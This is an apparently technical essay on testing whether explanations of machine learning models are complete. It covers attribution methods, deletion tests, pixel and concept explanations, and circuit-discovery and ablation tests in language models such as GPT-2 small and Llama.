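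Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that excludes i, and f(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their real values and the rest have their baseline values. In any single order the changes add up to f(x) − f(x′), so their averages do too. An image has too many possible orders to calculate the averages exactly. With 10,000 pixels, even one order takes about 10,000 runs of the model, while integrated gradients typically takes 20 to 300.

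For most networks, a computer can't evaluate the integral exactly, so it adds up the gradients at a limited number of points, which introduces a small error. Sundararajan and his colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the error within 5 per cent, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the sum and adding points if it is off. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) measured the error for a weather model. For the 50 forecasts with the largest errors, four points recovered a median of 96 per cent of the change in output, but the shortfall varied a good deal and sometimes exceeded 5 per cent. For two forecasts of conditions during Hurricane Laura, four points recovered 99.4 per cent for temperature and 98.8 per cent for rainfall, and 64 points recovered 99.99 per cent.

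Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* that the gap equals the error in approximating the integral. They then built a network entirely from polynomials, for which eight well-chosen points give the exact answer apart from rounding. Its accuracy was within a percentage point of an ordinary network's on all five of their datasets. A developer can therefore eliminate the gap, by using more computing time or accepting some limits on the network's design, without learning whether the explanation includes every cause.

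### A correct sum can hide every cause

Consider a model with two inputs that outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 if both or neither are:

f = a + b − 2ab

When a and b are both 1, the output is 0, and changing either one to 0 would raise it to 1. The model clearly uses both. With a baseline of a = b = 0, both inputs equal t at every point on the straight path, and the gradient for a is 1 − 2b, or 1 − 2t. Its attribution is

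∫₀¹ (1 − 2t) dt = 1 − 1 = 0

and b's is the same. Shapley values agree. Whichever input switches first raises the output by 1, and the other brings it back down, so each has an average change of zero. The attributions add up perfectly, since f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) is also zero, but they give no credit to either of the model's two inputs.

A more accurate calculation makes the explanation less informative. If a program adds up the gradients at m evenly spaced points, as in the standard approximation, it gives each input a score of −1/m. That score is −0.25 with four points and about −0.016 with 64. These scores are the only signs of the two causes, and they shrink toward zero if someone follows the advice to add points until the sum is right.

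The bank's loan model behaves better. Let a be 1 for high debt and b be 1 for two missed payments, and let an output of 1 mean refusal. The rule "refuse anyone with either fault" is then

f = a + b − ab

For an applicant with both faults, the gradient for a along the path is 1 − t, which averages one half. Each fault gets one half, and the total is 1, as it should be. These attributions include both causes, while the letter about high debt left one out. A correct total doesn't guarantee that both causes are included, because scores of 1 for debt and 0 for missed payments would also add up to 1.

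Many methods split the same total differently. Sundararajan and his co-authors note that the straight line is only one of many paths from the baseline to the input, and that any of them gives a method with the summation property. In the first example, a path that raises a to 1 before changing b gives a score of +1 to a and −1 to b. Both causes now get nonzero scores, but the signs depend entirely on which one changes first. Another of their examples is a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. For inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while Shapley values give half to each. They concede that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

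The reason given for using a straight line in integrated gradients is that no other single path always gives equal credit to inputs that play identical roles. But Shapley values also give such inputs equal credit, because they average over several paths. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that every proof of the uniqueness of integrated gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

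*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses the choice of path to pass credit from an input back to whatever caused it in the world, such as from a gene to the protein that regulates it. The scores still add up, but an input that the model never uses can receive some of the credit. If low income led people into debt, the method could credit income for a bank's refusal even if the bank's model ignores income. Crediting causes in this way might help a biologist find the origin of an effect, but it would be a false account of what the model used.

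The choice of baseline can also hide a cause. Integrated gradients multiplies an input's average gradient by the difference between the input and its baseline value, so any input already at that value scores zero. If the baseline is no debt and no missed payments, an approved applicant with neither gets zero for both inputs, even though the model approved the applicant because they had no debt or missed payments.

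One remedy is to score groups of inputs as well as single inputs. For a + b − 2ab at a = b = 1, the scores would be +1 for a, +1 for b and −2 for the pair, which still add up to zero but omit nothing. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups can succeed. However, the number of possible groups doubles with every added input.

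### What the scores imply about nearby inputs

People often read an attribution as a prediction. An applicant who learns that debt contributed one half of a refusal may conclude that paying it off would help. Three different rules give that same explanation to an applicant with both faults:

| Rule | Formula | Score for debt | Score for missed payments | Output once the debt is paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
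| Refuse for either fault | a + b − ab | ½ | ½ | 1 (still refused) |
| Refuse only for both | ab | ½ | ½ | 0 (approved) |
| Average the two faults | (a + b)/2 | ½ | ½ | ½ |

All three sets of scores are exact, and integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on each. They simply don't determine what happens next.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that using attributions to infer how a model behaves can be no better than guessing at random. The result covers any method, including integrated gradients and SHAP, that has the summation property and is linear, meaning that adding two models together adds their attributions. The other main assumption is that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

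A model with one input shows why. Suppose the output is 0 at the baseline of 0 and 5 at the real input of 10. The summation property requires the attribution to be 5. But the output could be rising, falling or flat near 10, as long as the total change from 0 to 10 is 5. The same argument applies to models that add up a separate curve for each input, because linearity makes integrated gradients and Shapley values give each input the change along its own curve. The richness assumption ensures that the class contains models whose output changes one way near the input, with offsetting changes elsewhere.

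Any rule that uses only the attributions to decide whether the output is rising or falling gives the same answer for two models with identical attributions. If one model's output is rising and the other's is falling, the rule is wrong about one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the probabilities of being right about the two models still add up to 1.

Defenders of these methods can fairly reply that the theorem proves only that bad cases exist, not that they are common among trained models. A user who knows more about the model may be able to rule them out. If the model is linear, for example, dividing an attribution by the input's distance from the baseline gives the input's weight, which predicts the effect of any change. The theorem also does not cover the plain gradient, because it lacks the summation property, and the gradient correctly describes the effect of a tiny change.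 For larger changes, the tester can run the model repeatedly on nearby inputs. One such run is enough to answer an applicant's question about paying off debt.

A narrower defence is that attributions are meant only to divide up a known total, not to predict anything. This is consistent with the theorem but gives up much of what makes the scores attractive. The blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) argues that SHAP provably does the right thing for models that add up a separate function of each input, but that this is no evidence that it gives meaningful explanations of complicated models. Even in the simple case, "the right thing" means recovering each function's contribution at one input, which doesn't reveal whether the function is rising or falling there, as the curve from 0 to 5 shows.

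### Deleting the cited inputs

Deletion tests replace the accounting with an experiment. If an explanation cites everything that matters, then deleting what it cites should destroy the output, and keeping only what it cites should preserve it. ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations of language models, named the two scores "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency":

comprehensiveness = p(whole input) − p(input without the cited part)

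sufficiency = p(whole input) − p(cited part alone)

where p is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and a sufficiency score near zero. Feng and her co-authors use the same two differences for networks that process graphs, under the names Fidelity⁺ and Fidelity⁻.

The 50 applicants with both faults show what each test can detect. Deleting an input here means setting it to "no fault". The probability of refusal is either 0 or 1.

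| Cited inputs | Drop when deleted | Drop when kept alone |
|---|---|---|
| High debt | 0 | 0 |
| Two missed payments | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |
| Income, which the model ignores | 0 | 1 |

Deleting the debt changes nothing, because the missed payments are enough for a refusal. A tester who deletes one input at a time would conclude that neither the debt nor the missed payments matter, and would score debt no higher than income. The second test shows that debt alone is enough to keep the refusal, while income alone is not. Together, the results support the correct conclusion that debt is a cause and that the explanation omits another. The deletion test can therefore detect omissions, but it can't reliably identify irrelevant inputs.

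Neither score penalises an explanation for citing unnecessary inputs, and one that cites the whole input scores perfectly on both. Researchers therefore normally compare explanations of the same size or delete inputs gradually in order of importance.

Lucatelli and colleagues took the gradual approach with their weather model, which has about 4.8 million input values. They deleted values in order of their attributions, replacing each with its average in the training data, and measured how far the forecast moved. For comparison, they also deleted values at random and in order of size. Deleting by attribution moved the forecasts more than either alternative, both on 50 random forecasts and on the 50 with the largest errors. When forecasting a quantity at a given place, they never deleted its previous value there. The model copies that value directly to the output, so any ranking that put it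 first would have looked good.

In another test, they deleted each of the model's 166 input fields, such as temperature at one height, one at a time and checked whether the fields with larger attributions had larger effects. The results were good, but if two fields carry the same information, deleting only one of them may change the output little. All of these results are evidence that integrated gradients ranks influential inputs near the top of its list, but they don't establish how much of the list a reader needs to include everything important.

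A deeper problem is that deletion creates inputs unlike any in the model's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to tests that alter pixels, since the score may drop only because the altered image is unusual. They found no experiment that could separate a faulty model from a bad explanation or from the side effects of altering the input, so they judged methods by their mathematical properties instead. The same problem arises outside images. For example, deleting the debt from a bankrupt applicant's record creates an unrealistic record of a bankrupt person with no debt.

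The choice of replacement values can reduce the strangeness of an altered input but not remove it. Feng and colleagues fill the gaps with values taken at random from elsewhere in the same graph and average over ten such shuffles. They still warn that the altered graphs may affect the scores, and they use the scores only to compare methods tested with the same alterations. A drop in output after deletion may therefore overstate the importance of what was deleted. An output that persists after deletion is more informative, because it must either have some support in what remains or be the model's default answer when given very little input.

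### Sufficient and necessary pixels

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) combines the two deletion tests into a definition of a complete explanation. A set of pixels is sufficient if the model still gives the original label when all other pixels are masked. It is necessary if masking only those pixels changes the label. A complete explanation is a set that is both sufficient and necessary and contains no smaller set that is both.

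This definition gives the right answer for an applicant with two faults. High debt and missed payments are each sufficient but not necessary for the refusal, so the complete explanation has to contain both. The definition fails, however, for slightly more complicated rules. Suppose a bank refuses large loans to anyone with either fault, and somebody with both faults asks for a large loan. The pair "large loan" and "high debt" is enough for a refusal, and removing the pair leads to approval. Neither is enough alone, so the pair counts as a complete explanation even though it omits the missed payments. An explanation can therefore be both sufficient and necessary without naming every cause.

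The definition can also leave an output with no explanation. Kelly and Chockler argue that a complete explanation always exists because the whole image qualifies, but it qualifies only if masking all of it changes the label. For a + b − 2ab at a = b = 1, masking both inputs leaves the output unchanged, and no set of inputs is both sufficient and necessary.

A label leaves out the model's confidence in it. In one photograph of a washbasin, ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, gave the correct label with a confidence of 0.6. A tiny set of pixels was sufficient for the same label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. Kelly and Chockler therefore add a threshold, δ. A δ-complete explanation must be complete and must keep at least δ times the original confidence. A 1-complete explanation must reproduce the original confidence exactly, which in practice means to four decimal places. Kelly and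 Chockler call the extra pixels needed for this "adjustment pixels".

For the washbasin, the δ-complete set had a confidence of 0.757, higher than the whole photograph's, and masking it changed the label to "toilet seat". Adding the adjustment pixels brought the confidence down to 0.6, and the resulting 1-complete set covered 82 per cent of the image. Most explanations would leave those pixels out because they don't support the label, but they are part of why the model wasn't more confident.

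Finding the smallest sets is computationally intractable, so the program approximates them:

1. It ranks the pixels by an estimate of how much each one contributes to the label.
2. It adds them in that order to a blank image, while masking the same pixels in a copy of the original.
3. It stops when the first image has the right label with enough confidence and the second has lost it.
4. To reach the original confidence, it adds further pixels, starting with the lowest-ranked if the confidence is too high and with higher-ranked ones if it is too low.

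Kelly and Chockler ran the program on three classifiers and three collections of photographs, including about 4,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand categories. It took about 6 seconds per image for ResNet50 and MobileNet, and 16 for Swin_t. With δ set to 1, ResNet50 needed the fewest pixels for both sufficient and δ-complete explanations. Swin_t also needed few pixels for sufficient explanations, but its complete explanations were generally the largest. MobileNet needed far more pixels than the other two for sufficient explanations, but relatively few adjustment pixels. Lowering δ to 0.5 made the δ-complete sets smaller and increased the number of adjustment pixels.

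Averaged over the three classifiers, a sufficient set, which is enough to get the label, covered about 4 per cent of the image, while a 1-complete set, which recovers the full output, covered about 53 per cent. When the researchers ranked the pixels with LIME instead, the figures were 14 and 54 per cent, so the choice of ranking mainly affected the size of the sufficient set. The program doesn't find the smallest sets, so all of these figures are upper limits on how much of the image is needed. Even so, an explanation that highlights one small patch may be enough for the label and still leave out much of what determined the model's confidence.

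These sets also have the problem of unnatural inputs, since a sufficient set covering 4 per cent of a photograph is a fragment on a blank background. In one case, ResNet50 labelled both the whole photograph and such a fragment "ladybug". Adding at most 20 more pixels from the photograph to the fragment changed the label to "eft", a young newt. So a set that is sufficient by itself may stop being sufficient when more of the real image appears. Kelly and Chockler propose a stricter definition that requires the label to stay the same under other maskings as well, though their program only approximates it.

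### Concepts instead of pixels

Even a complete set of pixels may mean little to a reader. Concept-based explanations use properties that people can recognise, such as the presence of wheels, and usually identify them from a network's internal activations. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) describe many such methods as adding an encoder and a decoder inside the network. The first part of the network turns an image into activations. The encoder reduces these to a short list of concept values, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activations from that list. The rest of the network then computes an output from the rebuilt activations, which lack whatever the concepts failed to capture.

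The loan model illustrates the errors that the framework distinguishes. Suppose its activations record debt and missed payments, but the only concept found is debt, so the decoder always fills in "no missed payments". With the detour, the model then refuses 250 applicants instead of 350. Each error below is a root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared difference over the 1,000 applicants.

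| Error | What it compares | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Original and rebuilt activations | 0.39 |
| Fidelity error | Outputs of the model and of the detour | 0.32 |
| Model-completeness error | The model's output and the best possible prediction from the concepts | 0.29 |
| Additivity error | The detour's output and the sum of the concepts' scores | 0 |
| Attribution error | The model's output and the sum of the concepts' scores | 0.32 |

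The additivity error is zero because the detour's output depends only on debt, and debt gets all the credit for it. A check of the sum against the detour would find nothing wrong, though the explanation lacks one of the model's two causes. The omission appears only in the comparison with the original model. Kůr and colleagues prove two relations that hold in general:

model-completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

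attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error

L is the largest factor by which the rest of the network can magnify a change in the activations. In the loan example, L is 1. If the decoder and the rest of the network only multiply values by fixed weights and add them up, the additivity error is always zero and the attribution error equals the fidelity error.

Any test based on outputs can miss lost information, as the first two rows show. The detour loses the information that 150 applicants missed payments, but it gives the wrong output for only 100 of them. The other 50 also have high debt, so it still refuses them, and the fidelity error doesn't count the omission. The reconstruction error does, but it would equally count the loss of information that the model never uses.

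The second problem was substantial in a real network. Kůr and his co-authors tested five ways of finding concepts in ResNet50, using 5, 25 or 50 concepts and 25,000 ImageNet photographs in each of three runs. Just before the network's final layer, the fidelity error was only about a quarter of the limit set by the reconstruction error, and at an earlier point it was about a tenth. Most of what the concepts failed to reconstruct was in directions that had little effect on the output. A large reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an explanation omits something important, although a sufficiently small one guarantees that the outputs nearly match.

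For four of the methods, the concepts' scores added up almost exactly to the detour's output, as the theory predicts. The fifth method used a more flexible decoder, and its scores did not add up to the output. The theory's upper bound on the attribution error was hundreds of times too high for this method, so it offered no practical assurance.

The model-completeness error is a less demanding test of the concepts, because it allows any formula for predicting the output from them. An earlier measure by Yeh and colleagues (2020) also tests whether concepts retain enough information, but it compares predictions with the correct labels, whereas Kůr and colleagues compare them with the model's outputs. The newer measure is better suited to explaining a model, because the model may get the label wrong. In the ResNet50 tests, fitting new formulas reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9 per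 cent, so little of the error came from a poor choice of formula.

Allowing any formula also makes the measure easy to satisfy. A single concept that meant "the bank will refuse this applicant" would predict every decision and have a model-completeness error of zero, but the explanation would mention neither debt nor missed payments.

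## Testing whether a circuit contains every part the model uses

To explain how a model reaches its decisions, a researcher has to examine its internal parts, propose a circuit and test whether the circuit leaves anything out. Many current tests come from a study of how one small language model fills in a name.

### The indirect-object circuit

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", its indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the attention heads that OpenAI's GPT-2 small uses to complete such sentences. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured how much higher the right name's logit was than the wrong name's. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities.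 The difference was 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences.

The researchers worked backwards from the output:

1. They ran the model on a sentence but changed what one head sent directly to the output, substituting what the head sent when the sentence contained three unrelated names. A sharp fall in the logit difference meant that the head was helping to supply the answer.
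2. They used the same kind of patching to find the heads that influenced those heads, and then the heads further back.
3. They examined which words each head attended to and what it copied, in order to work out its role.

The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some detect a name that has already appeared ("John") and mark its position. Others use this signal to make later heads attend less to the repeated name, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. The circuit also includes two heads that work against the right answer and eight backups that take over when the name movers are removed.

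Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone by replacing the output of everything outside it with an average over sentences with the same template but three different names. Averages over the ordinary task sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which is a clue to the answer.

Let M be the full model, C the circuit and F the average logit difference. The paper sets three criteria for a good circuit:

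- Faithfulness: the circuit alone performs about as well as the full model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: the circuit contains every part that the model uses for the task.
- Minimality: every head in the circuit makes a difference, at least once certain other heads are gone.

The circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13 per cent of 3.56, so it achieved 87 per cent of the full model's performance. To test minimality, the researchers looked for a set K of other heads whose removal made head v matter:

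|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

Here "∖" means "without". For example, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24 without the four heads that turn attention away from the repeated name, and 1.01 with one of the four restored. Every head passed, though some by a small margin. For two of the backup heads, the largest difference was 0.04, about 1 per cent of the full model's score.

### Damaging the circuit and the model in the same way

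A circuit can be faithful and still omit parts that the model uses, so Wang and colleagues devised a stricter test of completeness. It requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike after the same damage to both. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should stay small. If the circuit really contains everything the model uses, removing K leaves the same working parts in both. When K is empty, the formula is just the faithfulness gap. For the bank's loan model, suppose the proposed circuit is the debt component alone. Removing that component from the circuit leaves 0 refusals, while removing it from the model leaves 150, so something is missing.

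A large circuit has too many subsets to check them all. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, and testing each one requires running both the damaged circuit and the damaged model on many sentences. The researchers therefore tested random subsets, each group of heads with a shared role, and subsets found by a greedy search. The search built up K one head at a time, at each step adding whichever of ten random candidates made the gap largest.

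The random subsets and the groups produced only small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the full model's original score, so the circuit failed the strict test. Any such search gives only a lower limit on the largest gap, and a small result may mean that the search was too weak.

The greedy search also revealed little about what was missing. The subsets it found combined heads with different roles. One had four heads: one that works against the right answer, two that attend to the previous word and one that helps detect the repeated name. The paper leaves the reason for these gaps as an open problem.

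A comparison with a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which lacked the backups and the opposing heads, shows the value of the strict test more clearly. The simpler circuit's faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it matched the full model better than the 26-head circuit did, and a researcher who judged by faithfulness alone would have preferred it. But tests with random subsets and whole groups were enough to show that it was incomplete.

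### The removal test

Later studies usually replace the search over subsets with a single removal. They ablate the whole circuit and measure how much of the behaviour survives in the rest of the model. This is the strict test with K equal to C. Let m be the chosen measure, such as the logit difference, and let m(∅) be its value when the tester ablates everything. The two scores are then

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

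completeness score = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. The second name is confusing, because a lower score is better.

Suppose the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0, the circuit alone 3.6 and the model without the circuit 1.2. Faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9, and the completeness score is 1.2/4 = 0.3. The circuit reproduces most of the behaviour, but the parts outside the circuit can still produce 30 per cent of it.

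The two scores don't have to add up to 1. If m is the number of refusals, the debt component alone scores 250/350 = 0.71 for faithfulness and 150/350 = 0.43 for completeness. The total exceeds 1 because either component can refuse the 50 applicants with both faults.

Both scores are necessary because each can miss an omission that the other detects. Suppose another bank's model refuses only applicants who have both high debt and missed payments, and a researcher proposes the debt component as the circuit. Ablating that component stops all refusals, so the completeness score is a perfect 0, even though the circuit lacks half of the mechanism. The faithfulness score detects the omission because the debt component produces no refusals on its own.

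### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied both scores to circuits made of neurons, which are much smaller units than attention heads. Each neuron is a single number that an MLP block computes on the way to its output. The task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which should continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether a noun was singular or plural. They kept the highest-ranked neurons as the circuit and tested it on 40 other pairs.

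They ranked neurons using either integrated gradients or RelP. They applied integrated gradients to neurons instead of inputs, with the other sentence in the pair as the baseline. RelP is faster because it treats the network's nonlinear steps as fixed for a given sentence, so a single pass scores every neuron. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons had almost perfect scores for both faithfulness and completeness.

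Arora and colleagues needed circuits about 100 times as large when their units were the numbers that the MLP blocks output instead of the neurons inside the blocks. A behaviour may therefore appear to involve a large part of the model only because the researcher divided the model into unsuitable units.

These scores cover only the kind of unit that the researchers could ablate. The neuron circuits contain no attention heads, which keep running during the tests, so the results are evidence only that few other neurons matter. The indirect-object circuit has the opposite limitation. It contains only heads, and the MLP blocks keep running even though they matter for the task. When Wang and colleagues ablated every MLP block after the first, the average logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning that the model on average gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

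In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested circuits in a model they had designed to be easier to explain. It has five layers, was trained on simple children's stories, and allows only eight neurons in each MLP block to be active at a time. Given the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons retained 95 per cent of this probability. But when the researchers ablated those 11 neurons, the probability of "eat" was still 20 per cent of its original value. For 14 of 15 further prompts, they found circuits of at most 50 neurons that reached 95 per cent faithfulness, with a median of 12 neurons. The first example shows that a circuit can meet this target while parts outside it still support the answer, so meeting the target does not show that the circuit is complete.

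### A circuit for learning from examples in a prompt

Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. A prompt might contain several sentences about animals labelled "foo" and several about food labelled "bar", followed by a new sentence for the model to label. The model can't have memorised the answer because the labels are arbitrary.

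*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) proposes a mechanism by which three models, each with three to four billion weights, label a new sentence using labeled examples in the prompt. Heads in the middle layers store the topic of each example at the position of its label. Later "reader" heads compare the new sentence's topic with the stored topics and copy the labels of the examples that match. "Brake" heads counteract the advantage that the most recent label would otherwise have.

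To test the circuit in one of the models, Qwen3-4B, they kept its heads and replaced the output of every other head with the output from another prompt that used the same labels. They did this only at the last position, where the model gives its answer. The heads that store the topics at earlier positions ran as usual, so the experiment tests whether the circuit can retrieve the stored labels, not whether it contains everything needed to store them. The measure is the margin, which is the natural logarithm of the right label's probability minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 0.55 means that the right label is about 1.7 times as probable as the wrong one. Gao and Gao give most of their results as changes from the intact model, which imply these margins:

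| Heads kept at the last position | Margin, "foo" and "bar" | Margin, "quil" and "zorp" |
|---|---|---|
| All heads (intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| No heads | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| Circuit of 79 heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of about 79 heads | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| Circuit of 189 heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random set of 189 heads | −0.09 | 0.16 |

Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60 per cent of the margin, but the shares in the table are 49 per cent for "foo" and "bar" and 59 per cent for the rarer labels. With averages as the replacement values, the shares were 60 and 77 per cent. The random sets did no better than keeping no heads, so the circuit's size alone doesn't explain its performance.

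Part of the shortfall could not be traced to individual heads. Gao and Gao ablated each of the 640 heads in the first twenty layers separately, and no single ablation lowered the margin by as much as 0.04. Yet ablating all the non-circuit heads in those layers together lowered it by 0.16 for "foo" and "bar" and by 0.29 for the rarer labels. A circuit can therefore be noticeably incomplete even when no single missing part is important. Adding a few heads won't complete such a circuit, because the missing contribution is spread over hundreds of them.

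The larger circuit includes 110 more heads, which the researchers had found using prompts with meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food". Its margin was more than double the intact model's. Gao and Gao regard this as evidence that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. The result does show that the circuit can produce the right answer without the other heads. But the margin rose because those heads, on balance, lower it, which means they also affect the model's output. Wang measures faithfulness by distance from the full model, and by that measure the larger circuit is less faithful than the smaller one. Its margin for "foo" and "bar" differs from the intact model's by 0.89, compared with 0.28 for the smaller circuit.

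The 189 heads do very well on the removal test. In an instruction-tuned version of the model, ablating them lowered the margin by 0.61 for "foo" and "bar" and by 1.00 for the rarer labels. Ablating every head lowered it by 0.60 and 1.00, so the heads outside the circuit had no measurable effect on the margin once the 189 were gone. But this test is poorly suited to finding omitted heads that oppose the answer, because they have little left to oppose once the heads that supply the answer are removed.

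When researchers choose among hundreds of heads by measured effect, some will seem important only because of the particular prompts used. To guard against this, Gao and Gao selected groups of heads on one set of prompts and tested them on a newly drawn set. Ablating 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.74 on the new prompts, while ablating 20 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Ablating 24 brakes raised it by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for random heads. These effects were clearly not due to chance in selecting the heads, but the new prompts came from the same pools of sentences, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of input.

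### How the replacement values change the score

Ablating a component requires choosing what replaces its normal activity, and that choice can change how complete a circuit appears. In the loan model, the debt component alone refused 250 applicants and agreed with the full model on 90 per cent of all applicants, but only because the other component's activity was replaced with a value that meant "no missed payments". If the replacement comes from a random applicant instead, it has a 15 per cent chance of signalling missed payments. The reduced model then refuses about 363 applicants, which is closer to the full model's 350, but it often refuses the wrong people and agrees with the full model on only 82 per cent of applicants.

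Gao and Gao found a more extreme case. When they used average activations from ordinary text as replacements, the margin fell to between −0.79 and −0.88, whether they kept the circuit, a random set of heads or no heads. These averages were about 2.5 times as far from the heads' normal outputs as averages from the task's own prompts. So many unusual values at once kept the later layers from working normally, and the test couldn't distinguish a good circuit from a bad one.

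Replacements that resemble the original prompt too closely cause the opposite problem. In an early version of the experiment, Gao and Gao took replacement activations from the next prompt in their file. That prompt contained the same sentences with a different pair of labels, so the replacements still carried information about the right answer. With these replacements, the 79-head circuit scored 0.49 above the intact model for the labels "foo" and "bar", compared with 0.28 below it when the replacements came from different sentences.

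Setting activations to zero avoids such leaks, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a component's average output. The best replacement value depends on the model, and zero is a more natural choice in the one Korznikov and colleagues built, where nearly all neurons are at zero for any given word.

The replacement values also determine the baseline, m(∅), in the normalised scores. In the earlier example, the circuit alone scored 3.6 and the model without it scored 1.2. If ablating everything left a score of 1 instead of 0, the same two measurements would give a faithfulness of 0.87 and a completeness score of 0.07. The circuit would appear almost complete, although the model without it still scored 1.2. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders concluded more generally in *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not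 Robust* (2024) that a circuit's faithfulness score depends on the tester's choice of ablation as well as on the circuit. Two published scores are therefore comparable only if the researchers ablated in the same way.

### Comparisons with random circuits

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question. They worked mainly with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges, or connections between components. For each edge, they estimated how much the answer would change if the edge carried its value from a corrupted question. In multiple-choice tests, the corrupted version kept the answer options but replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" They then built a circuit from the edges with the largest estimated effects. They repeated this for nine rewordings of the question and kept whichever of the ten circuits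 best matched the model on the original question.

Their measure of faithfulness treats overshooting and undershooting alike:

1 − min( |m(M) − m(C)| / |m(M) − m(corrupted)|, 1 )

Here m(corrupted) is the full model's score on the corrupted question. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1, and one that is too far above or below it scores 0. Circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3 per cent of the total, scored about 0.6 on average on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects.

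Wu and Barez also scored the complement of each circuit, which is the model without the circuit's edges. On MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions, the complements scored about 0.1 to 0.2, roughly the same as circuits made of random edges. The random circuits are a useful baseline because even a circuit that captures nothing can score above 0 on these questions. The corrupted version still contains the answer options, which affect the model's preferences among the letters.

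Wu and Barez take the low scores as evidence that the critical information flows through their circuits. But the complements scored low for every method they tried, including methods whose circuits matched the model poorly. They explain that a poor circuit and its complement may both fail to reproduce the answer alone, as with the bank that refuses only people with both faults. A low complement score therefore shows that the circuit contains something the model needs, but not that it contains everything the model needs. A more direct control would be to delete the same number of random edges from the full model. If that did as much damage, we could learn little about the chosen edges from the low complement scores.

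A formal hypothesis test makes such comparisons more precise by fixing in advance what counts as a pass. For example, a researcher could draw 999 random circuits of the same size as the proposed one. If the proposed circuit is no better than a random draw, it has a one in a thousand chance of beating all 999. A faithfulness score of 0.9 on its own is less informative, because random circuits might score 0.85.

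*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduces tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit and whether the circuit is minimal. The paper applies these tests to six circuits from earlier research. Circuits that researchers had deliberately built into a model met the criteria, which is some evidence that the tests recognise a correct circuit. Circuits discovered in transformers met them to varying degrees.

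The result still depends on which hypothesis the researcher tests. Beating random circuits is a low standard, because most random sets of 26 heads in GPT-2 small would probably omit something essential for the indirect-object task. Requiring exact agreement with the full model is such a high standard that, with enough sentences, a test would detect the gap of 0.46 between the circuit and the model and reject the circuit, even though it achieves 87 per cent of the model's performance. A statistically significant difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researcher still has to decide how large a difference matters.

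### Testing what each part does

Two researchers can propose the same circuit but disagree about what its parts do. Suppose one claims that a component of the loan model responds to high debt, and the other that it responds to low income. Any test that only keeps or ablates the component will give both explanations the same score.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2022, can distinguish them. The researcher has to specify what information each part of the circuit passes on. The test then replaces each part's activity with its activity on another input for which that information is the same, and replaces all activity outside the circuit with activity from random inputs. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

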